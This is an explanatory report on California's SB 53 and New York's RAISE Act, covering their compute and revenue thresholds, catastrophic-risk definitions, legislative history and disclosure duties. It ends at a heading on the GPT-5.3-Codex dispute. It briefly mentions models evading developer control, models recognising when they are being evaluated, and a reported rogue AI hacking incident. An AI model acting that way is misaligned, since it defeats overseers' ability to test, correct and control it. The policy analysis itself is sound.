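# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as Safety Law for Frontier AI

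## How two states came to write safety law for frontier AI

California and New York were the first American states to pass laws aimed at catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws impose duties that no federal statute does. The largest companies that build these models must publish a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and notify a state office of certain serious incidents.

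The two laws are very similar because New York rewrote its own in March 2026 to follow California's text. Each is also much milder than the bill its legislature first passed. California's first bill included shutdown requirements, yearly audits and penalties for harm, and New York's would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither governor accepted these provisions.

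### Frontier models and the compute threshold

Both laws define a foundation model as an AI model that learns from a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

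Outside these statutes, "frontier" refers to capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the most capable foundation models of the day. The statutes instead use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. That figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, which *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

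Lawmakers had practical reasons to prefer a threshold based on compute. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, if only to set a budget, so they know early whether the law will apply. Test results are available only once the model exists, and effects on the public only after release. Engineers also have fairly settled methods of counting operations, and data center operators could in principle check a developer's figure. The cost of training also limited how many developers the law would cover. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a run at the higher threshold would cost about $100 million and thought that very few American companies had yet spent that much on one.

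The same report that sets out these advantages warns against relying on compute alone. Better algorithms keep lowering the amount of training needed to reach a given level of ability, and developers now get much of their improvement from computing done while a model answers rather than while it learns. Training compute also doesn't show who uses a model or for what. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute works best as an easy first filter for companies that may deserve a closer look, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act use it as the deciding test for which models they cover.

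### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the two laws refers back to one term. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which is the amended RAISE Act, define "catastrophic risk" in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to either of two results:

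- death or serious injury for more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.

The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would, in a human, be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
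- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk requires both large-scale harm and certain conduct by the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer published soon after the signing, lists the two side by side as if either were enough, which makes the law look much broader than it is. If a swindler uses a model to commit ten thousand separate frauds worth $200,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the $1 billion threshold. A cyberattack that human hackers direct at every step does not count as autonomous conduct, however costly it is. A model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could foreseeably follow.

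The term also excludes risk from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, so destroying valuable data could count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

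The exclusion for public information reflects the California Report's view that lawmakers should consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to existing ones, such as those from search engines. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), connects the whole definition to that idea. In its example, a search engine can point someone to papers on deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine the findings and guide that person through production.

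### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

The effort began with SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried through California's legislature in 2024 but that did not become law. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to the Assembly committee's later account, before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a safety protocol and the means to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and the bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and adjusted the law's scope, and operators of large computing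 clusters would have had to vet their customers.

SB 1047 would also have penalized developers whose models caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a $100 million training run, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages and injunctions.

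Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering where a system was used or what decisions it affected. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

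The objection about small models supports a wider law, while the objection about basic functions supports a narrower one. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, addressed neither. It kept the same compute threshold and also ignores the setting in which a model is used, but it changed how much developers must do.

Newsom remained open to state regulation despite his veto. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, called the decision "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a press release from Wiener's Senate office.

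### The California Report and "trust but verify"

Newsom asked three academics for a better-founded approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and on 17 June published the final California Report, which did not endorse any bill.

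The California Report on Frontier AI Policy follows the principle of "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so policy should draw on their expertise, but companies have sometimes withheld what they know. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which suppressed research into the harm from smoking, and energy companies whose internal documents recorded the risk of climate change. They add that they are not imputing the same motives to AI developers. From these cases they conclude that companies should publish their safety practices and test results, outside evaluators should be able to examine models without fear of legal reprisal, whistleblowers should be protected, and a government office should collect reports of harm.

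The advice on incident reporting was to begin with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms, because useful reports are hard to find in a system that collects everything. Agencies would then study the reports and widen the criteria where they found gaps, and the advice included giving them the legal authority to do so. SB 53 followed the first part of this advice, but it gives no agency the power to widen the list of reportable incidents. The yearly review it assigns to the Department of Technology covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers.

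The report also supplied some of the evidence that Newsom had found lacking. Between the veto and June 2025, AI companies had disclosed more worrying findings about their own models. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them under a standard covering help with building weapons of mass destruction. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Researchers had also found that some models could tell when they were being evaluated, which makes the evaluations less reliable. Most of this evidence came from developers' tests of their own products and showed capability rather than harm. The report accepted that limit but argued that lawmakers need not wait for evidence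 of harm, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage.

### SB 53: the transparency law

Wiener's second bill was an attempt to turn the report into law. The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. Even this gentler text lost a good deal before the final vote, in amendments that the Assembly committee attributes to the need to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators

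- removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue line for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- moved risk assessments of models in internal use from public documents to confidential summaries for the state.

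Most of these cuts weakened the "verify" part of the working group's formula. According to the committee's analysis, the audit requirement had matched the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. Without that requirement, a large frontier developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and how involved they were with each model, but the act does not require it to hire any. Contractors also lost their protection, so any outside testers and auditors a company hires have none under the act.

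Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, it said that federal rules would be better, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached consensus. It preferred disclosure duties to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates," and pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft already published the kind of documents the bill required. If so, the law would change little at first. Anthropic argued that the benefit would come later, since without legal requirements, competition might lead companies to scale back their safety and disclosure programs.

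The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless amended. These three groups argued that it singled out companies by size even though a small firm could build a dangerous model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. The California Report supports this argument, since it cautions against thresholds based on general features of a company. Two other objections were weaker. The groups objected to a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error, but that is the maximum, and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. They also objected that a company may not have all the facts within 15 days of an incident, but the act lets it file an amended report later. They asked for at least 60 days to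 correct a violation before any penalty, but did not get it.

The state senate gave final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a year to the day after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California justified the law by citing the federal government's failure to enact a comprehensive AI policy and offered it as a model for the nation. The working group's three leaders gave a measured endorsement in the same announcement, saying that the act "moves us towards" their principles. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* had already called the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

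### The RAISE Act and its rewriting

New York's legislature had moved earlier, passing the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the California Report appeared. The bill was closer in spirit to SB 1047. It applied to developers that had spent $100 million or more on computing, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and required incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Most importantly, it prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* reported that Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Assemblymember Alex Bores, compared it to seatbelts and airbags, saying no parent would let a child ride in a car without them.

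Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the RAISE Act, and by then California had enacted SB 53. She opened talks with a proposal nearly identical to California's law, according to City & State New York (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened a veto if legislators rejected the substitute. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pressed for lower penalties and a 15-day reporting period like California's. Hochul's stated reason for seeking changes was that the bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", as she wrote in her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

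The compromise was made through a chapter amendment, a procedure peculiar to New York in which the governor signs the bill as passed and legislative leaders agree to pass a second bill with the changes she wants. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amending bill followed in January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

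Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact", whereas City & State New York called the changes a complete rewrite. The amending bill supports the second description because it repeals the whole article that Hochul had signed and replaces it with a new one. Accounts of the act from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the law that takes effect in 2027.

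New York's legislators gave up the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models in the exchange. They also gave up the "safety and security protocol", which was replaced by California's "frontier AI framework". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the protocol would have required a developer to detail its testing procedures and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations. They also gained DIGIT, a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can make rules, and large frontier developers must register with it.

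Neither law currently requires safety measures before training starts or prohibits releasing a model because it is dangerous. New York bars large frontier developers from operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers ownership and contact details. Both laws penalize developers for failing to publish or report required information and for making false statements, and they penalize large developers for breaching their own frameworks. Harm alone does not lead to a penalty, although both laws preserve existing rights to sue. The closest either law comes to a safety standard is requiring a company to keep the promises in its own framework.

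The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports under SB 53. The main duties and dates are as follows.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers; review at least yearly | Same |
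| Transparency report | All frontier developers, by the release of each new model; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | Same |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers, to Cal OES, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify | To DIGIT, every three months or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts |
| Report of a critical safety incident | To Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | To DIGIT within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred |
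| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | To an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Disclosure statement | None | Large frontier developers; renewal at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | None in the act |
| Maximum civil penalty for the main violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
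| Annual state report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

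## Which companies and models the laws cover

Whether either law covers a developer depends first on how much computing went into its models, then on its revenue. A company with no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under either law, however high its revenue.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The company still appears to fall under both laws, but the duties that apply to individual models may not cover some of the strongest models on the market.

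### Compute: more than 10^26 operations

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts the computation used for the original training run, later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Including reinforcement learning matters because much of a modern model's skill at science and coding comes from it.

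The total must exceed 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations equally and does not adjust for precision, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers counts as much as multiplying two 32-bit numbers, although a chip can do the 8-bit multiplication much faster.

SB 53 does not mention failed experiments, generating artificial training data, or running a large model to produce answers for training a smaller one. Because the statute lists what the count of computing "shall include", an official could argue that the list is not exhaustive. A developer could reply that none of this work is part of training the model in question.

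Duties can begin before a model is finished, because the law covers a company once it starts a training run on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The model itself meets the definition only after training has passed that number, so until then the law covers the developer but arguably not the model.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California also forbids developers to silence or punish employees who handle such risks, and requires developers to tell those employees their rights.

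SB 53 requires a smaller developer's transparency report to give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The report doesn't have to include test results or risk assessments. The act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips the report faces no fine under the act.

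### Revenue: more than $500 million

The revenue test counts the gross revenue of a frontier developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Google DeepMind's total therefore includes the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, most of which comes from advertising. The test doesn't count the revenue of an investor that has a large stake in the developer but no control.

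Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a startup that earns $600 million for the first time in 2026 gets the heavier duties on 1 January 2027. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lower tier however powerful its model was.

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

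The heavier duties are the frontier AI framework, the summaries of risk assessments and, in New York, the disclosure statement. California also requires large frontier developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

### Worked examples

The three developers below are invented. Each has trained only the model shown and has no affiliates.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | Status | Duties |
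|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2×10^26 | $2 billion | Large frontier developer | All |
| Birch | 2×10^26 | $80 million | Frontier developer | Lighter ones only |
| Cedar | 9×10^25 | $30 billion | Neither | None |
| Cedar, after 2×10^25 of further training | 1.1×10^26 | $30 billion | Large frontier developer | All |

Alder's and Birch's models may be equally dangerous, but only Alder must explain how it assesses the danger. If a company with $450 million in revenue took control of Birch, their combined revenue of $530 million would move Birch into the upper tier.

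Cedar has no duties, although its revenue is fifteen times Alder's. It could add another 10^25 operations to its model and still have none, because the total would be exactly 10^26, which does not exceed the threshold. If it plans 2×10^25 operations of further training, it becomes a large frontier developer on the day that training starts, and it must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the new version. Splitting the training into ten small updates would not avoid these duties, because the count is cumulative.

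Cedar could also stay below the threshold by training a new model from scratch with better algorithms and stopping again at 9×10^25. Each new model has its own count, so a company can train any number of models below the threshold without becoming a frontier developer.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its training compute

Many of Anthropic's models are in a position similar to Cedar's, though the company as a whole probably is not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in ability.

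According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Kaplan also predicted that even a developer that put no limit on the pace of its research might stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 operations. It would still need a great deal of computing, but much of that would go into experiments and synthetic data.

Kaplan's article is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a reader could take his compute figure to cover only that early stage. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote on X that the figure also includes the later stages. If that is accurate, Kaplan's figure covers the main parts of the statutory count.

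Developers often build a new release by continuing to train an older model, and SB 53 counts the computing used for both the original and the later training. If Anthropic counted only the newest stage for some releases, its figures for those releases would be lower than the statutory totals.

"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same LessWrong thread, thought the statement consistent with more than 10^26 operations for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable lines, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. This is an outsider's guess, and such guesses are uncertain. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations, but he lowered that figure after the disclosure. Without the developer's own records, an outsider can't reliably tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

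Anthropic itself is still covered by the laws. A company becomes a frontier developer once it trains a single model above the threshold or starts a single run intended to pass it, and SB 53 has no provision for that status to lapse. Anthropic accepted that the act applied to it when it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. It also does not appear to be looking for a way out of the law, since it has been urging lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25, as 机器之心 reports.

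The disclosure matters more for individual models, because SB 53's framework, transparency report, summaries of internal risk and duty to report incidents all concern frontier models. If a Claude model trained with 8×10^25 operations were involved in a critical safety incident, the act would encourage Anthropic to report it but would not require it to. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect the relevant employees of a frontier developer who disclose a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold.

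Companies can publish the same information voluntarily, and Anthropic already issues system cards with its models. But the legal minimum is shrinking as models grow more capable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If the strongest models need fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the law will guarantee less and less of that evidence. A rival that matched Anthropic's efficiency from the start and never planned a run above the threshold would have no duties under the law.

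### Internal, open-weight and foreign models

A model can be a frontier model without ever reaching the public. A developer that keeps one for its own staff doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when it makes the model available to a third party. Giving an outside firm access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't trigger the duty either. The other duties still apply. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and developers must report incidents inside the company that meet the legal definition. The Hugging Face incident did not meet that definition, and *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes it as outside SB 53.

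Internal models are often a company's strongest. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. SB 53's rules on internal use apply to such a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

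SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Publishing the parameters makes the model available for use, modification and copying, so a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases them. A frontier developer is someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a frontier model, so a hospital, for example, does not become one by fine-tuning a downloaded model for its own records.

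This wording may leave a gap. Suppose Cedar trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and publishes it, and an unrelated company then trains it further with 2×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used more than 10^26 itself. Read literally, the act would treat neither as a frontier developer, so neither would have a frontier developer's duties for the model.

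SB 53 contains no territorial clause. It applies whether or not a developer has an office, servers or customers in California, so on paper a Chinese or French company that meets the compute test has the same duties as one in San Francisco. New York's act covers only frontier models offered or operated in the state, a condition that a developer selling access over the internet can easily meet, wherever it is based. Whether the Constitution allows either state to regulate companies outside its borders in this way is a separate question.

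Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act also exempts universities engaged in academic research. This difference matters little while a training run above the threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, but it could matter more if computing becomes cheap enough for a university consortium to afford one.

### How the definitions can change

In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expected advances in computing and continued investment to carry more models over SB 53's threshold. That may still happen, since cheaper computing makes large runs affordable for more companies. But better algorithms can keep models below the threshold by reducing the computing needed to train them, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this effect has been very strong at Anthropic.

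No California agency can change the thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators replaced that power with a yearly review by the Department of Technology. The department only recommends changes, and the legislature must pass a new law to make them. New York's thresholds are also set by statute. DIGIT can write rules, but a rule ordinarily cannot change a number in a statute.

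SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to weigh whether the test for coverage is simple, whether outsiders can check the result, and whether developers can, where possible, determine before training if the law will apply. The department must also consider comparable thresholds elsewhere and follow any federal definition so far as it suits the act's purposes. It accepted public comments on the review only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

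The simplest change would be a lower compute threshold, such as the 10^25 operations that Anthropic favors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes that figure. In October 2026 he attacked a federal draft bill, saying that Anthropic had written it and that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

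Kaplan's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison. Most of the 2026 Claude models exceed 10^25 by less than a factor of ten, if they exceed it at all. Sacks's concern about the cost to startups is more persuasive, but a revenue test can address much of it. If a state lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a startup with $80 million would have no new duties. They would begin once its revenue passed $500 million, which may be what Sacks means by "eventually".

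A test of a model's abilities would track risk more closely than any count of operations, but it is hard to choose what to measure. Kaplan's article examines pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it as a basis for voluntary limits on AI development. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its o3 model had 0.902, so a limit on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 was more capable, scoring 149 on the capability index against GPT-4.5's 137, because reinforcement learning had added so much. A company could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost.

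A broad capability index is harder to manipulate, since a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. But as with any test, a developer can't get the score before training the model, so it can't know in advance whether the law will apply.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some of these problems come from attaching duties to individual models. The alternative, entity-based regulation, is to identify the companies doing frontier AI work and regulate what they do across all their models. Possible criteria for identifying them include spending on AI research, total computing capacity and revenue.

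Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for this approach. If a company's advantage comes from thousands of experiments, artificial data and AI agents that help with research, the size of its largest training run is a poor measure of the risk the company creates. A company test would also remove the incentive to stop a run just short of 10^26 operations, and it would cover unreleased models regardless of how much compute they used. Outsiders can check a public company's revenue or research budget more easily than the number of operations in a private training run.

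One attempt at such a test was a ballot measure proposed in California in January 2026. It would have created a California AI Safety Commission with authority over "frontier AI companies". The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) explained that the term meant entities of a specified scale that conduct substantial AI research and development in the state. That definition would cover a company like Cedar if it did its research in California, but not a foreign developer that only sells there.

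The usual objection to a company test is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Trade groups made this argument against SB 53, and Bommasani and colleagues support it. The argument gets stronger as training gets cheaper. A company test can also cover too much. A bank might spend a billion dollars on fraud-detection AI that poses no catastrophic risk, so the test would still need a way to identify frontier work, probably by looking at the models. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited coverage but argues that the law's value depends on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

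SB 53 already mixes the two approaches, since its revenue threshold and whistleblower rules concern the company while its reports concern the model. A company must exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds before the heavier duties apply, so it can avoid them by training efficiently or by earning little. Adding a second route into the upper tier, based on total spending on frontier AI research, would cover a wealthy laboratory whose models all stay below 10^26 operations. It would not cover a small company with a dangerous model, and only a lower compute threshold or a capability test could do that.

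California's government now favors much wider coverage. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Companies now below both thresholds would then have safety duties, and the legislature would have to decide whether a ten-person startup should meet the same standards as Anthropic.

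## What companies must publish and whether they must follow it

Both laws require each large frontier developer to follow a frontier AI framework that it writes itself. Neither state approves the framework first, and the developer can change its promises later.

SB 53 had its first public test in February 2026, less than six weeks after it took effect. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy was ambiguous and that it had complied with the law.

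### The frontier AI framework

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. The table lists each subject with the answer from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 and designates as its SB 53 framework.

| The framework must describe how the developer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| builds national, international and industry standards into the framework | Draws on ISO 42001, the AI risk framework of the federal standards institute NIST, and early proposals for "responsible scaling policies" |
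| sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control; most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory" |
| applies safeguards based on those assessments | "Appropriate" safeguards; no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level |
| reviews risks and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | A written justification, informed by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
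| uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| updates the framework and decides when a modified model needs a new report | A review at least every 12 months; a list of events that may trigger lighter testing |
| secures the weights (the learned parameters) of unreleased models | Encryption, approval by several people, logging and physical access controls |
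| identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | A summary of a separate internal response plan |
| makes sure that it carries all this out | The name of the responsible company; further detail in another policy |
| manages risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Covers internal models "in some cases" |

OpenAI's framework is fairly concrete about securing model weights but much vaguer about safeguards. It attaches no specific safeguard to any tier, and OpenAI decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI uses test scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a new tier, but the framework doesn't include those scores.

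A vague framework may well satisfy SB 53. The act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, so a company can cover them all without committing to any specific number. The act also defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that a statement of good intentions doesn't meet that definition. But the act doesn't say how much detail a protocol needs.

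A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change can take effect before publication, so a company could work under new rules for a month before the public sees them. The justification doesn't need an official's approval.

### Reports at release and summaries for the state

A substantially modified frontier model needs a transparency report just as a new one does. On top of the basic facts required of every frontier developer, a large one must summarize

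- the assessments of catastrophic risk it made under its framework;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- any other steps it took to fulfill the framework for that model.

Together, these summaries let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did for a particular model. The allegation against OpenAI relied on that kind of comparison.

Whether an updated model needs a new report depends partly on what the developer considers a substantial modification. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a case from 12 February 2026, when Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. The mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added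 that it had run further safety tests. A week afterward it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The score doesn't prove this, since a model can also do better if it uses more computing on each answer.

The public won't see the summaries of risk from internal model use that large frontier developers periodically send to Cal OES. SB 53 exempts the summaries from the state's public records law and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A company must summarize whatever assessments it makes, but its own framework determines how often it makes them and how thorough they are.

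Companies may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The redaction clause doesn't require them to give the state the full text.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about carrying out and complying with their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because both conditions must hold, an honest but careless claim of compliance could still break the law.

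### What New York adds

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects. That wording would make a bare promise of appropriate safeguards harder to defend.

New York also gives the state more control over the summaries of internal risk. DIGIT has a say over their schedule and may share them with other government bodies. California's information-sharing clause mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports but not these summaries.

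A privately held developer must list in its disclosure statement everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it and anyone who did in the previous five years. It must also name three people officials can contact. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed and will charge them for the cost of running the program.

DIGIT's power to make rules could matter more than any of this. DIGIT may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as making companies send it their frameworks. This power covers what companies disclose, so DIGIT could perhaps require a company to publish the test scores that would trigger extra safeguards, but the act doesn't clearly authorize it to set those scores.

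### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

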